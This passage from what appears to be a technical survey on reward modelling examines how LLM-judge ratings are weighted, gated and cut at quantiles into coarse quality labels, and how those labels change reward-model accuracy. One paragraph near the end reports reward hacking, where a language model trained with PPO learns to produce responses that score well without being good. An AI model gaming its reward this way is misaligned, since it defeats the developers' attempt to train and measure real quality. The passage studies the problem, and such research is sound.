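| 0.8 | 0.997 | 4 |

The argument holds well for the overall ranking but less well for the labels. Even when the two aggregate scores correlate at 0.99, one label in twelve changes, because many responses lie close to a threshold. Nearly all of these changes are between neighbouring classes.

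High correlations between dimensions do not show that the labels are right. The correlations may come from a halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression of a response largely determines all six ratings. If that impression is wrong, changing the weights cannot correct the labels.

The argument fails when dimensions conflict. Fang and colleagues give completeness twice the weight of conciseness. If these were the only two dimensions, with equal spreads and a correlation of ρ between them, the correlation between the totals before and after swapping their weights would be (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ). That is 0.93 when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.50 when ρ is −0.5. Such conflicts are likely in datasets of responses from strong models, because the responses may differ less in overall quality than in how they balance detail and brevity.

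It also fails when the spreads are very unequal, as in the earlier table, and when one rare failure should determine the combined score. For example, if harmful content occurs in one response in a thousand, a weighting that scored all of those responses wrongly would still correlate almost perfectly with one that scored them correctly.

Published sensitivity tests usually report averages, which can hide such changes. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, scored three AI research agents on 70 tasks. They gave equal weight to the share of yes-or-no checks that a report passed and to the average of five expert ratings. Under four other weightings, each agent's mean score moved by less than one point. They also report that the agents' order stayed the same, but the order they give, with Claude first and o3 last, reverses the one in their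 main results. Anyone who wants to rely on this test would have to repeat it first.

For coarse labels, the more useful test is to recalculate the aggregate scores with several plausible sets of weights and count how many labels change. This takes little work because the judge does not have to rate anything again. Responses whose labels change are also good candidates for human review.

### What people say matters and what they reward

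Developers could ask users how much weight to give each dimension. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared users' stated priorities with their behaviour in PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned in the previous section. Its 1,396 participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and helpfulness from 0 to 100, then scored responses from 21 models.

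On average, participants rated helpfulness (90) and factuality (89) highest. Among responses to the same prompt, however, score was most strongly associated with length, which the survey had not asked about. Responses one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, after controlling for other features and the model that wrote them. Relevance to the prompt was associated with a 3.7-point increase, and phrases expressing caution with almost no change.

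This does not show that people misreport their priorities, because the text features measured the attributes poorly. Caution phrases, for instance, had almost no connection with how safe participants found a response. When the researchers instead described each model by how other participants perceived it, people who said they cared more about an attribute did give higher scores to models that others found strong on it. An LLM judge's rating of "clarity" or "completeness" is probably closer to such a perception than to a word count, so stated priorities may be a reasonable source of weights for these ratings.

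This result is a stronger reason to be cautious about weights fitted to preferences. Fang and colleagues reward conciseness, but PRISM participants favored longer responses. Fitting weights to such preferences could give conciseness a zero or negative weight, even if the judge rated it accurately. However, the typical PRISM response had only 57 words, so longer answers may often have been better. This preference may not hold for today's much longer responses.

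### Vetoes and gates

With any moderate set of weights, a harmful response can still score well, because high scores on other dimensions offset a low safety score in a weighted sum. In the first example, safety would need a weight of about 0.18, with the other weights reduced in proportion, for the sound response to outscore the harmful one. Even then, a harmful response with 10s on every other dimension would score 8.4.

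Averaging on a logarithmic scale makes low ratings lower the combined score more. This is the weighted geometric mean, which raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With Fang and colleagues' weights, the harmful response gets 7.22 and the sound one 7.27, so the order is now right, but by only 0.05.

Asthana and colleagues use a more direct method, a veto. Experts rate each report on five criteria from 0 to 3, and the total becomes 0 if any rating is 0, so a report that fails one criterion scores the same as one that fails all five. The veto rejected 41 percent of the reports by Claude Opus 4.6, 30 percent of those by Gemini and 10 percent of those by o3. Gemini received more zeros than Claude (74 against 62), but on fewer reports.

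A veto also makes the result depend on the lowest rating, so rating errors matter more. If a judge has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a response on each of six dimensions, a veto on any dimension would reject 11 percent of faultless responses, while a veto on safety alone would reject 2 percent.

A veto that lowers only one dimension's score can be outweighed by high scores on the others. Singh, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *OG-Rank*, trained a model to rank medical orders for clinicians. An LLM judge scored its answers from −3 to 3 on five dimensions, with weights of 3 for the decision, 2 for safety and 1.5 each for clinical validity, specificity and format. A catastrophic safety failure sets the safety score to −3, whatever the other safety checks show, but the other four scores still count. An answer with such a failure and perfect scores elsewhere gets 3 × 7.5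 − 3 × 2 = 16.5, which is more than the 14.25 for an answer that scores 1.5 on every dimension.

For coarse labels, a developer can keep the weighted sum unchanged and label any response with a safety rating of, say, 3 or lower as bad. The developer should apply this rule after dividing the responses into classes by score. If the developer instead gives these responses the lowest aggregate score before the division, the bad class keeps its planned size, so each harmful response added to it moves a borderline bad response into the normal class.

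### Credit that depends on another dimension

A failure on one criterion should often reduce the credit for another rather than fail the whole response. For example, covering every part of a question is worth little if the claims are false. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call it false credit when a criterion adds to the reward even though the condition that makes it meaningful is missing. Penalties can also be applied when the condition that makes them meaningful is missing. Leaving out a medical warning, for instance, should count against a response only if the response gives medical advice.

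Their method, GEAR, uses an LLM to draw a graph of which criteria depend on which others. A judge gives each criterion a score between 0 and 1, which the method treats as a probability. If criterion B depends on criterion A, the adjusted score is

adjusted B = B × (A + (1 − A) × λ),

where λ is the share of credit that B keeps if A fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when B applies only if A holds. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

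Suppose completeness scores 0.9 and factual correctness is a strong prerequisite for it. If factual correctness also scores 0.9, the adjusted completeness score is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.83, close to the original. If factual correctness scores only 0.3, the adjusted score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.40. A hard gate that required at least 0.5 for factual correctness would have reduced the completeness score to 0.

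Lv and colleagues trained two language models with each kind of reward and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Plain sum, with the conditions written into each criterion | 69.9 | 70.4 |
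| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum, probably because the judge's scores are noisy and a score just below the limit removes credit that the response deserves. With other judges, GEAR still beat the plain sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points. The choice of dependencies also matters, since connecting criteria at random gave a slightly lower score than the plain sum on the medical benchmark.

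GEAR also removes some credit that it should keep. In 300 human-labelled cases, it preserved 65 percent of the credit for criteria whose conditions were met, while hard gates preserved 23 percent. Strengthening GEAR's reductions removed more false credit but lowered the benchmark scores.

These results come from training a language model directly on the reward, using a method that compares responses to the same prompt, so they do not show that GEAR would improve coarse quality labels. A developer could try GEAR on Fang and colleagues' six dimensions by converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and using one fixed graph for all prompts, in which completeness depends on factual correctness. It is even easier to write the condition into the judge's instructions, for example by asking the judge to count only correct information towards completeness. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, that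 change alone gave more than half of GEAR's improvement over the plain sum.

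## Cutting the scores at quantiles

Once every response has a single score, two thresholds turn the scores into classes. Fang and colleagues place the thresholds at quantiles of the scores, which takes one line of code. This fixes the class sizes in advance and affects what a Gaussian reward model can learn from the labels.

### The rule and the class sizes

The tail share q is the fraction of responses meant to fall in each of the bad and good classes. After centring the scores, a developer sets the lower threshold τ1 at their q quantile and the upper threshold τ2 at their 1 − q quantile. A response whose score equals a threshold goes in the class above it.

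With q = 0.25 and no tied scores, 18,000 responses get 4,500 bad labels, 9,000 normal ones and 4,500 good ones, whether they come from an excellent LLM or from one that fails at most prompts.

A response's label also depends on the other responses in the dataset. Suppose a response scores higher than 70 percent of a dataset and is labeled "normal". If the developer doubles the dataset by adding a weak model's responses, which all score lower than this one, the same response scores higher than 85 percent of the new dataset and becomes "good". Developers should therefore not merge labels from datasets cut separately. "Good" is a stricter standard in PersonalLLM, where strong LLMs wrote all the responses, than in a dataset with many poor responses.

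How often the two responses of a pair share a class depends on the class sizes and on the correlation between their scores. If the scores were independent, both responses would be good in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent of pairs, both bad in another 6.25 percent and both normal in 25 percent, or 37.5 percent in total. One response would be good and the other bad in 12.5 percent of pairs. In practice, responses to the same prompt tend to have similar scores. If scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 within pairs, 52 percent of pairs share a class and only about 4 percent combine a good response with a bad one.

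If a response appears in several pairs, the developer must decide whether to count it once or several times when setting the thresholds. In PersonalLLM, eight responses to a prompt can form 28 pairs. Counting each response once gives the planned class sizes among the responses, but not necessarily among the pairs the model trains on.

### Centring and the numbers in the loss

Centring the scores does not change any label, because both thresholds shift by the same amount as the scores, as they do when a judge is uniformly severe. In the first section's worked example, centring moves the thresholds from 6.50 and 8.25 to −0.90 and 0.85, which are still 1.75 apart.

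The thresholds' numerical values still matter because they set the scale of the learned reward. Centring moves the zero point to roughly the average training response but does not change the unit, which depends on the distance between the thresholds.

A sensible zero point also makes the start of training easier. If the two new output layers of Fang and colleagues' model return zero at first, the function that keeps the variance positive initially sets s to about 0.83. With the centred thresholds, the model then gives every response a probability of 0.14 of being bad, 0.71 of being normal and 0.15 of being good. With thresholds of 6.50 and 8.25, it would give every response a probability of almost 1 of being bad, and a normal response would have an anchor loss of about 33 instead of 0.35.

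A wide gap between the thresholds can cause a similar problem even after centring. If an external reward model's scores put the thresholds at −6 and 6, the untrained model would assign almost all its probability to the normal label for every response, and the initial loss on a good response would be about 29. Fang and colleagues give the anchor loss a weight of 0.1 for all three of their scorers, although the scorers use different units. Dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation would put the scorers on a common scale without changing any labels.

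The unit matters again when a developer uses the reward model to train a language model. Fang and colleagues multiply the penalty for moving away from the starting model by 0.02. If a change of unit doubles every reward, the same coefficient has half its former effect, unless the training software rescales the rewards.

The labels depend only on the order of the scores, but the thresholds depend on their values. If a judge scores most responses between 8 and 9 but gives a few very low scores, the centred thresholds may be, say, −0.3 and 0.8, which puts a response with the average score close to the bad class. A developer who wants the loss to depend only on the order as well can keep the labels and set the thresholds in the loss to −0.67 and 0.67, the quartiles of a standard normal distribution.

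A developer should label held-out responses using the average and thresholds from the training set. If these were recalculated on the held-out set, the labels would no longer show a real difference in quality between the two sets.

### Ties at a threshold

Tied scores change the class sizes. Suppose 60 of 100 responses score below 9.0, 30 score exactly 9.0 and 10 score above it. The 75th percentile falls among the tied responses, so the upper threshold is 9.0. The "at or above" rule then labels 40 responses good instead of 25. Requiring a score above the threshold would label only 10 good. No threshold can get closer to 25, because any threshold puts all 30 tied responses in the same class.

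At the lower threshold, the same rule makes the bad class too small. If 15 responses score below 7.0 and 25 score exactly 7.0, the 25th percentile is 7.0 and only 15 responses are labeled bad. Ties at either threshold can therefore only raise labels.

If more than half of the responses have the same score, the two thresholds can be equal. For example, if 20 responses score below 9.0, 60 score exactly 9.0 and 20 score above it, τ1 and τ2 are both 9.0, which gives 20 bad labels, 80 good labels and no normal labels. The two anchor labels of each response are then always identical, so they cannot determine both r and s.

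Rounding errors can hide ties. Computers store numbers such as 0.1 only approximately, so two responses with different ratings but equal weighted sums may get computed scores that differ in the last decimal place and fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Fang and colleagues' six weights are all multiples of 0.05, so multiplying them by 20 gives the whole numbers 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2, and sums of whole numbers have no rounding error.

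A developer can break ties with the judge's expected scores, described earlier, or with a second judge's scores. Dividing the tied responses at random also restores the class sizes, but the labels then contain no information about which of those responses are better. The developer can also leave the tied responses without anchor labels, because the loss does not need a label for every response, but this removes borderline cases from the labeled data, so the model may learn standard deviations that are too small.

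### How much information the classes keep

Cutting a score into three classes discards information, and the amount depends on q. Statisticians measure information by how precisely the data can determine an unknown number. If labels keep 80 percent of the information about a mean, 100 labels can estimate it as precisely as 80 exact measurements.

Suppose a response's quality follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, and each label records the class of a random draw from that distribution. The two thresholds lie c standard deviations below and above r, so a fraction q of the draws falls beyond each one. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) gives formulas for the information that such classes keep.

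For the mean, the calculation uses the height of the standard normal curve at each class boundary. For each class, subtract the height at its lower boundary from the height at its upper boundary, square the difference and divide by the probability of the class. The height is φ(c) at both thresholds and zero at the far ends of the scale. The bad and good classes therefore each contribute φ(c)² / q, and the normal class contributes nothing, which gives

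share kept on the mean = 2 φ(c)² / q.

For the standard deviation, the formula first multiplies each height by its position, which is −c or c, and then halves the final sum. The differences are −cφ(c) for the bad class, 2cφ(c) for the normal class and −cφ(c) for the good class. After squaring, dividing by the class probabilities and simplifying, the result is

share kept on the standard deviation = c² φ(c)² / (q (1 − 2q)).

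With q = 0.25, c is 0.674 and φ(c) is 0.318. The first share is 2 × 0.101 / 0.25 = 0.81, and the second is 0.455 × 0.101 / (0.25 × 0.5) = 0.37. The table gives the results for other values of q.

| Tail share q | Distance c of each threshold from the mean | Information kept on the mean, in percent | Information kept on the standard deviation, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.48 | 52 | 65 |
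| 0.10 | 1.28 | 62 | 63 |
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 72 | 56 |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 78 | 46 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 81 | 37 |
| 1/3 | 0.43 | 79 | 22 |

Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and made recommendations for normally distributed data. With three groups, Eubank's formula for the mean is highest at q = 0.27, where the groups keep 81.0 percent of the information. The usual choice of q = 0.25 keeps 80.8 percent, so it is almost ideal for estimating the mean.

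The best tail share for the standard deviation is much smaller. *Early Sample Measures of Variability* (David, 1998) recounts that in 1920 Karl Pearson compared ways of estimating a standard deviation from two quantiles and recommended the quantiles at 1/14 and 13/14. These are 65 percent as efficient as using all the data, while the two quartiles are only 37 percent as efficient. These figures match the table because, as Eubank shows, choosing the best quantiles for such an estimate is mathematically equivalent to choosing the best class boundaries.

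A Gaussian reward model has to learn both the mean and the standard deviation, so 0.25 may not be the best q for it. Lowering q to 0.15 would reduce the information about the mean from 81 to 72 percent but raise the information about the standard deviation from 37 to 56 percent. Fang and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms but do not work out which q is best. In their theory, thresholds that are too close together make the two anchor labels nearly redundant, while extreme thresholds make the labels too predictable.

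They also used only the 25th and 75th percentiles in their experiments on real data. One of their charts shows how well the reward model selects responses at different "quantiles", but these are quantiles of each response's predicted distribution, not thresholds for making labels. A developer using the trained model can rank responses by one of these quantiles instead of by r. For a response with r = 1 and s = 0.5, for example, the 10 percent quantile is 1 − 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.36. The training labels were the same throughout. The paper also writes q for the fraction of anchor labels available in its simulation, which makes the chart easier to misread.

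### Why thresholds for a whole dataset differ

The table assumes the thresholds lie symmetrically around one response's own mean. In the recipe, all responses share the same two thresholds, although their means and standard deviations differ.

Suppose the means r of different responses have a standard deviation of 0.8, and each response's own quality distribution has a standard deviation of s = 0.6. Quality over the whole dataset then has a standard deviation of 1, and cuts at the 25th and 75th percentiles lie at −0.67 and 0.67. For an average response, with r = 0, each cut is 1.12 of its own standard deviations away, so only 13 percent of its quality distribution lies beyond each cut. The table's values for a tail share of 0.13 therefore apply to this response, rather than those for 0.25, and its labels keep 69 percent of the information on r and 59 percent of the information on s.

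The labels are much less informative for a very good response. If r is 1.2, the label is good with probability 0.81, normal with probability 0.19, and almost never bad. The labels then reveal little beyond how often the score exceeds the upper threshold, and that frequency alone cannot separate a high mean from a small standard deviation. When both are unknown, the labels keep only about 6 percent of the information on r and 3 percent on s. Preference pairs that compare such a response with more ordinary ones may supply some of the missing information.

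No single q can suit every response. Eubank points out that placing the boundaries well requires knowing the mean and standard deviation being estimated. Earlier work that Eubank cites found that wrong guesses of these values do fairly little harm for a single normal distribution. But the example shows that the harm can be large when one pair of thresholds is used for responses of very different quality.

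All these figures are also upper limits, because they assume random draws of quality. A fixed scorer does not provide such draws, and no value of q can compensate for that.

### How scoring errors become label errors

The scorer's errors have the most effect on labels near the thresholds. To estimate the size of this effect, suppose true quality and score are both normally distributed, and the developer cuts the scores at their 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows the labels given to responses whose true quality is in the top quarter.

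| Correlation between score and true quality | Labelled good, in percent | Labelled normal, in percent | Labelled bad, in percent | Correct labels over the whole dataset, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48 | 45 | 7 | 52 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 38 | 2 | 61 |
| 0.9 | 77 | 23 | less than 0.1 | 77 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, nearly a quarter of the labels are wrong. Almost all of these errors put a response in a class next to the correct one, since only a very large scoring error can move a response between the lowest and highest classes.

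A correlation of 0.7 is a fairly optimistic assumption. The highest correlation between an LLM judge and the human scores on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays was 0.56, although errors in the human scores lower such figures. If the human scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality, and the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the human scores, the judge's correlation with true quality is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7.

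The accuracy of a response's label depends heavily on how far its true quality lies from the threshold. With a correlation of 0.7, a response whose true quality is exactly at the 75th percentile gets the good label only 39 percent of the time, because imperfect scores tend to lie closer to the average than true quality does. A response whose true quality is two standard deviations above the average gets the label 85 percent of the time.

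With a smaller tail share q, a smaller proportion of the responses labelled good are actually below average. At the same correlation of 0.7, this proportion is 17 percent when q is one third, 13 percent when q is 0.25 and 5 percent when q is 0.10. But a smaller tail share does not make it easier to find the very best responses. When q is 0.10, only 47 percent of the responses truly in the top tenth are labelled good, and most of the rest are labelled normal, along with average responses.

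A developer with human ratings can calculate these error rates for several values of q. The percentage of matching labels is a poor basis for comparing values of q because it depends on the class sizes. Labels unrelated to quality would still match 66 percent of the time with q = 0.10, against 37.5 percent with q = 0.25. *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association* (Agresti, 1976) compared several measures of agreement in ordering when the same normally distributed data are cut in different ways. Kendall's tau-b, which counts how often two classifications put pairs of items in the same order and allows for ties, usually came closest to the corresponding value for uncut data. Tau-b is therefore better for checking whether a scorer orders responses well, but a table of the classes is still needed to see which labels are wrong.

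### Fixed score intervals

The main alternative to quantiles is to use fixed thresholds on the scorer's own scale, such as 5 and 8 out of 10, for every dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this for its general data, which makes sense because its method ties good responses to the ratings 7 to 9. With quantiles, the top quarter of a poor dataset would count as good, and the model would learn to rate mediocre responses 7 to 9.

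With fixed intervals, adding weak responses to a dataset does not change the labels of the others, and most responses in a very strong dataset can be labeled good. The drawback, described earlier, is that the labels depend on the scorer's severity.

Fixed intervals can also leave a class almost empty. If 1 percent of responses are bad, 4 percent normal and 95 percent good, the labels keep only 23 percent of the information on the mean, even if the standard deviation is known. This imbalance is a disadvantage for training, but it may describe the data accurately. Forcing a quarter of the responses into the bad class would separate the responses better but would not change their quality.

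A score of 8 from a Skywork-series reward model has no stated meaning, so a developer has no natural starting point for fixed intervals. The developer can set thresholds by cutting the scores of a large reference set at quantiles, then use the same numerical thresholds for later datasets. Labels from different datasets are then comparable as long as the scorer and its prompt stay the same. The quality of the reference responses determines which later responses are labeled "good", so the reference set should resemble the responses the developer plans to use the reward model on.

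Human judgments can give the thresholds a clearer meaning. If people classify a few hundred responses from the reference set, the developer can set τ2 at the score above which responses are more likely to be good than not, and τ1 at the score below which they are more likely to be bad than not. The two tails may then differ in size, which the Gaussian loss allows because it requires only that τ1 be lower than τ2.

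### Thresholds by task or by prompt

Quantile thresholds computed over a whole dataset can give one type of task most of the good labels and another most of the bad ones. Setting thresholds separately for each type of task prevents this. The example below has four essays and four coding answers, labeled using whole-dataset quantile thresholds, per-task quantile thresholds, and fixed thresholds at 5 and 8. Both sets of quantile thresholds use q = 0.25.

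| Response | Score | Quantiles of all eight | Quantiles by task | Fixed thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 8.6 | good | good | good |
| Essay 2 | 8.2 | good | normal | good |
| Essay 3 | 7.9 | normal | normal | normal |
| Essay 4 | 7.0 | normal | bad | normal |
| Code 1 | 7.2 | normal | good | normal |
| Code 2 | 6.1 | normal | normal | normal |
| Code 3 | 5.4 | bad | normal | normal |
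| Code 4 | 3.0 | bad | bad | bad |

When each task has its own thresholds, an essay that scores 7.0 is labelled bad and a coding answer that scores 5.4 is labelled normal. These labels are right if the scorer gives essays higher scores than coding answers of the same quality, but wrong if the coding answers really are worse. The developer can find out which is true by calibrating the scorer on a human-rated sample from each task, as described earlier, and can then use the same thresholds for every task.

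Changing the labels does not remove the difference in rewards between tasks if the loss keeps separate numerical thresholds for each task. In the example, the thresholds are about 7.7 and 8.3 for essays and 4.8 and 6.4 for code, so a model trained with them would learn a reward of about 8 for a normal essay and between 4.8 and 6.4 for a normal coding answer. To remove the difference, the developer has to subtract each task's average from its scores and then use one pair of thresholds for all tasks. If the scores vary more on some tasks, dividing by each task's standard deviation makes the class sizes more equal.

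Each task also needs enough responses to estimate its quantiles accurately. If a developer estimates a 75th percentile from 200 responses, the share of future responses above it will typically differ from 25 percent by about 3 percentage points. The typical error rises to 8 points with 30 responses and 15 points with eight.

Setting thresholds for each prompt is impractical for most preference datasets, which have only two responses per prompt. The higher-scoring response would always be labeled good and the other bad, so the labels would repeat the scorer's comparison. With eight responses per prompt, as in PersonalLLM, every prompt would get two good, four normal and two bad labels, even if all eight responses were excellent.

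A model can predict a suitable threshold for a prompt instead of estimating it from a handful of scores. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) uses this idea to grade the responses that a language model writes during training. An additional output predicts a value for each prompt, and responses to the prompt are graded against it. This method doesn't need many responses per prompt, but the grades are still relative to the value predicted for that prompt.

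Setting thresholds separately for each prompt also removes all differences in score level between prompts, which made selection from a pool worse in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment. Using the same thresholds for all prompts, or for all prompts within a task, therefore usually suits coarse quality labels better.

### More classes, or the score itself

In theory, two thresholds are enough to determine a mean and a standard deviation, but a developer can use more. The Gaussian loss extends easily because the probability of each additional class is the difference between two values of Φ. The table shows what different divisions keep under the same assumptions as before, with thresholds placed symmetrically around the response's own mean.

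| Class sizes, in percent | Information kept on the mean, in percent | Information kept on the standard deviation, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 25 | 81 | 37 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 86 | 37 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 90 | 47 |
| 10, 20, 40, 20, 10 | 91 | 68 |

Splitting the normal class in the middle does not help estimate the standard deviation, because it shows only which side of the mean a draw fell on. Five classes, with small ones at both ends, keep much more information about both the mean and the standard deviation. They require no extra scoring when an automatic score already exists, but if a judge gives many tied scores, the classes may not have their planned sizes.

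Judging a division by a single number can hide this difference. In *Grouping Continuous Data in Discrete Intervals* (1987), Shaw, Huffman and Haviland measured information loss by the squared correlation between the continuous data and the grouped data. For a normal distribution in which each group takes its average value, this correlation squared equals the share of information kept about the mean. It therefore rises only from 81 to 91 percent, while the information about the standard deviation nearly doubles.

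The developer could also skip the classes and train on the score directly. For a Gaussian reward model, the loss would be the negative logarithm of the predicted normal density at the observed score. Fang and colleagues mention earlier work that trains directly on another reward model's values, but they do not compare that approach with their labels, so their experiments do not show that cutting the scores is better than using them uncut.

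Cutting the scores is likely to do the most harm when they are most predictable. Gelman (2015), in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad*, published McClelland's calculations for a related problem, in which a researcher cuts one variable into groups to estimate its relationship with another. Keeping only the top and bottom 20 to 33 percent always gave more precise estimates than splitting at the median. However, precision relative to using the uncut data fell as the relationship became stronger. These figures do not carry over directly to reward modelling, where the developer cuts the quantity that the model has to predict, but the same concern applies when a new model could closely predict an external reward model's scores.

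Classes have some advantages over scores. A response with an extremely low score of −40 is labeled bad like any other bad response, whereas a loss on the score would let it strongly influence the model. Small differences between scores are often noise, and classes remove most of them. People can also assign classes more easily than they can reproduce a reward model's scale, so a developer can combine human and automatic labels in one training set if both use the same definition of good and bad. Quantile thresholds do not guarantee a shared definition, so combining labels works best when the developer sets the thresholds using human judgments.

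## What the labels add to a trained reward model

Two papers compare reward models trained with and without coarse quality labels. Fang and colleagues found that the labels usually raised accuracy, often by several percentage points on RewardBench but by only about one on human votes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports mixed results for labels from an LLM and small, consistent gains for labels from experts. Nearly all these tests compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't measure the level of quality.

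### Results on RewardBench

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref, 9,000 from HelpSteer2, 20,000 from HelpSteer3 and 40,000 from PersonalLLM. They started from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used the largest only on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In each case they trained three models without quality labels: a Bradley–Terry model on soft preference labels, another on majority votes, and a Gaussian model. They also trained three Gaussian models with quality labels, one for each of their scorers. The Gaussian model without labels is the fairest baseline for these three because they differ from it only in using the labels.

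The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, for eight of the ten combinations of dataset and size.

| Dataset and model size | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority votes | Gaussian | With Skywork labels | With V4-Pro labels | With V4-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
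| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Of the 24 models with quality labels, 17 beat all three models without them, two tied with the best of the three, and five did worse. The gains were largest on MultiPref, the smallest dataset. On HelpSteer2 at 8 billion parameters, where the plain Gaussian model already reached 88.2 percent, the labels made almost no difference.

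Some of these differences may be due to chance. Fang and colleagues report no repeated runs on the real datasets, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that reward models with identical configurations can give inconsistent results. The table shows signs of such variation. On MultiPref, replacing soft labels with majority votes raised the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy by 13.9 points at the smallest size and lowered it by 3.6 at the largest. The smallest Bradley–Terry model scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so a 22-point gain over it is a poor estimate of what the labels contribute.

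### Results on human votes

PPE Preference, which uses votes from the public, is probably the more relevant benchmark. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Each reward model chose the pairs from the language model's own responses. They then collected 12,190 blind votes from people comparing the resulting models. Of the measures they tried, a reward model's accuracy on human votes best predicted how well the language model trained with it would do. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

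For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 93.8 percent on RewardBench, but the language model trained with it did no better with voters than the original Llama model. However, all nine reward models were strong. Among weaker ones, like some of those in the table, a higher RewardBench score may still indicate a better reward model.

The next table shows accuracy on PPE Preference, in percent.

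| Dataset and model size | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Gaussian | With Skywork labels | With V4-Pro labels | With V4-Flash labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four datasets, 1B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 60.9 | 60.3 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| PersonalLLM, 3B | 59.2 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 60.4 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 60.4 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 61.3 |

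The labels also helped here, but usually by only about one point. On MultiPref at 3 billion parameters, where the RewardBench gains were large, the model with V4-Flash labels scored lower on human votes than the plain Bradley–Terry model, at 58.2 percent versus 59.3 percent.

The labels also improved the predicted probabilities. Fang and colleagues measured this partly with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. Lower is better, and a model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. On PPE Preference, the 3B Gaussian model trained on HelpSteer3 had a cross-entropy of 0.93, so its confidence was misleading enough that predicting 0.5 for every pair would have been better. The labels reduced this to between 0.73 and 0.78. For the 8B model trained on HelpSteer2, they reduced it from 0.75 to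 between 0.65 and 0.68, slightly better than predicting 0.5 for every pair.

A developer who only wants high scores on these two benchmarks could skip the training and use the scorer, the 3B Skywork model. It reaches 93.1 percent on RewardBench and 66.5 percent on PPE Preference, higher than any model in the two tables. But the models trained with its labels gave probabilities that fit the human votes better than its own, which had a cross-entropy of 1.06.

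### Selecting responses and training a language model

Fang and colleagues also tested how well the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref select responses from a language model. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 500 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model picked the best of N responses, with N from 1 to 64, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the chosen response. All three models with quality labels selected higher-scoring responses than the models without them, and the one with Skywork labels did best.

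Selection improved further with ranking by a low quantile of the predicted quality distribution, which penalizes responses with a large standard deviation s. This suggests that s helps identify which scores to distrust, whether it reflects disagreement between people or uncertainty about the scorer's rating.

In a second test, Fang and colleagues trained the small Llama model on 20,000 samples with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Training with the plain Gaussian model or the majority-vote Bradley–Terry model soon lowered the responses' UltraRM scores. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well without being good. The models with quality labels gave stable results throughout. Fang and colleagues do not name the Bradley–Terry model with soft labels among those that degraded quickly,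 so quality labels may not be the only way to avoid the problem.

The scale of the rewards may explain part of the difference. Larger rewards weaken the penalty for moving away from the starting model unless the training software rescales them. Majority votes produced larger reward gaps than soft labels, and the plain Gaussian model's scale is arbitrary, so the penalty may have been weaker with these two models than with the others. Rescaling each model's rewards to the same spread before training would test this.

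Both tests also depend on UltraRM's scores. The V4-Flash labels improved the MultiPref model's choices according to those scores, but the same model was less accurate than plain Bradley–Terry on human votes. These two results come from different prompts and responses, so they don't directly contradict each other, but people might not have preferred the selected responses.

### Identification or extra information

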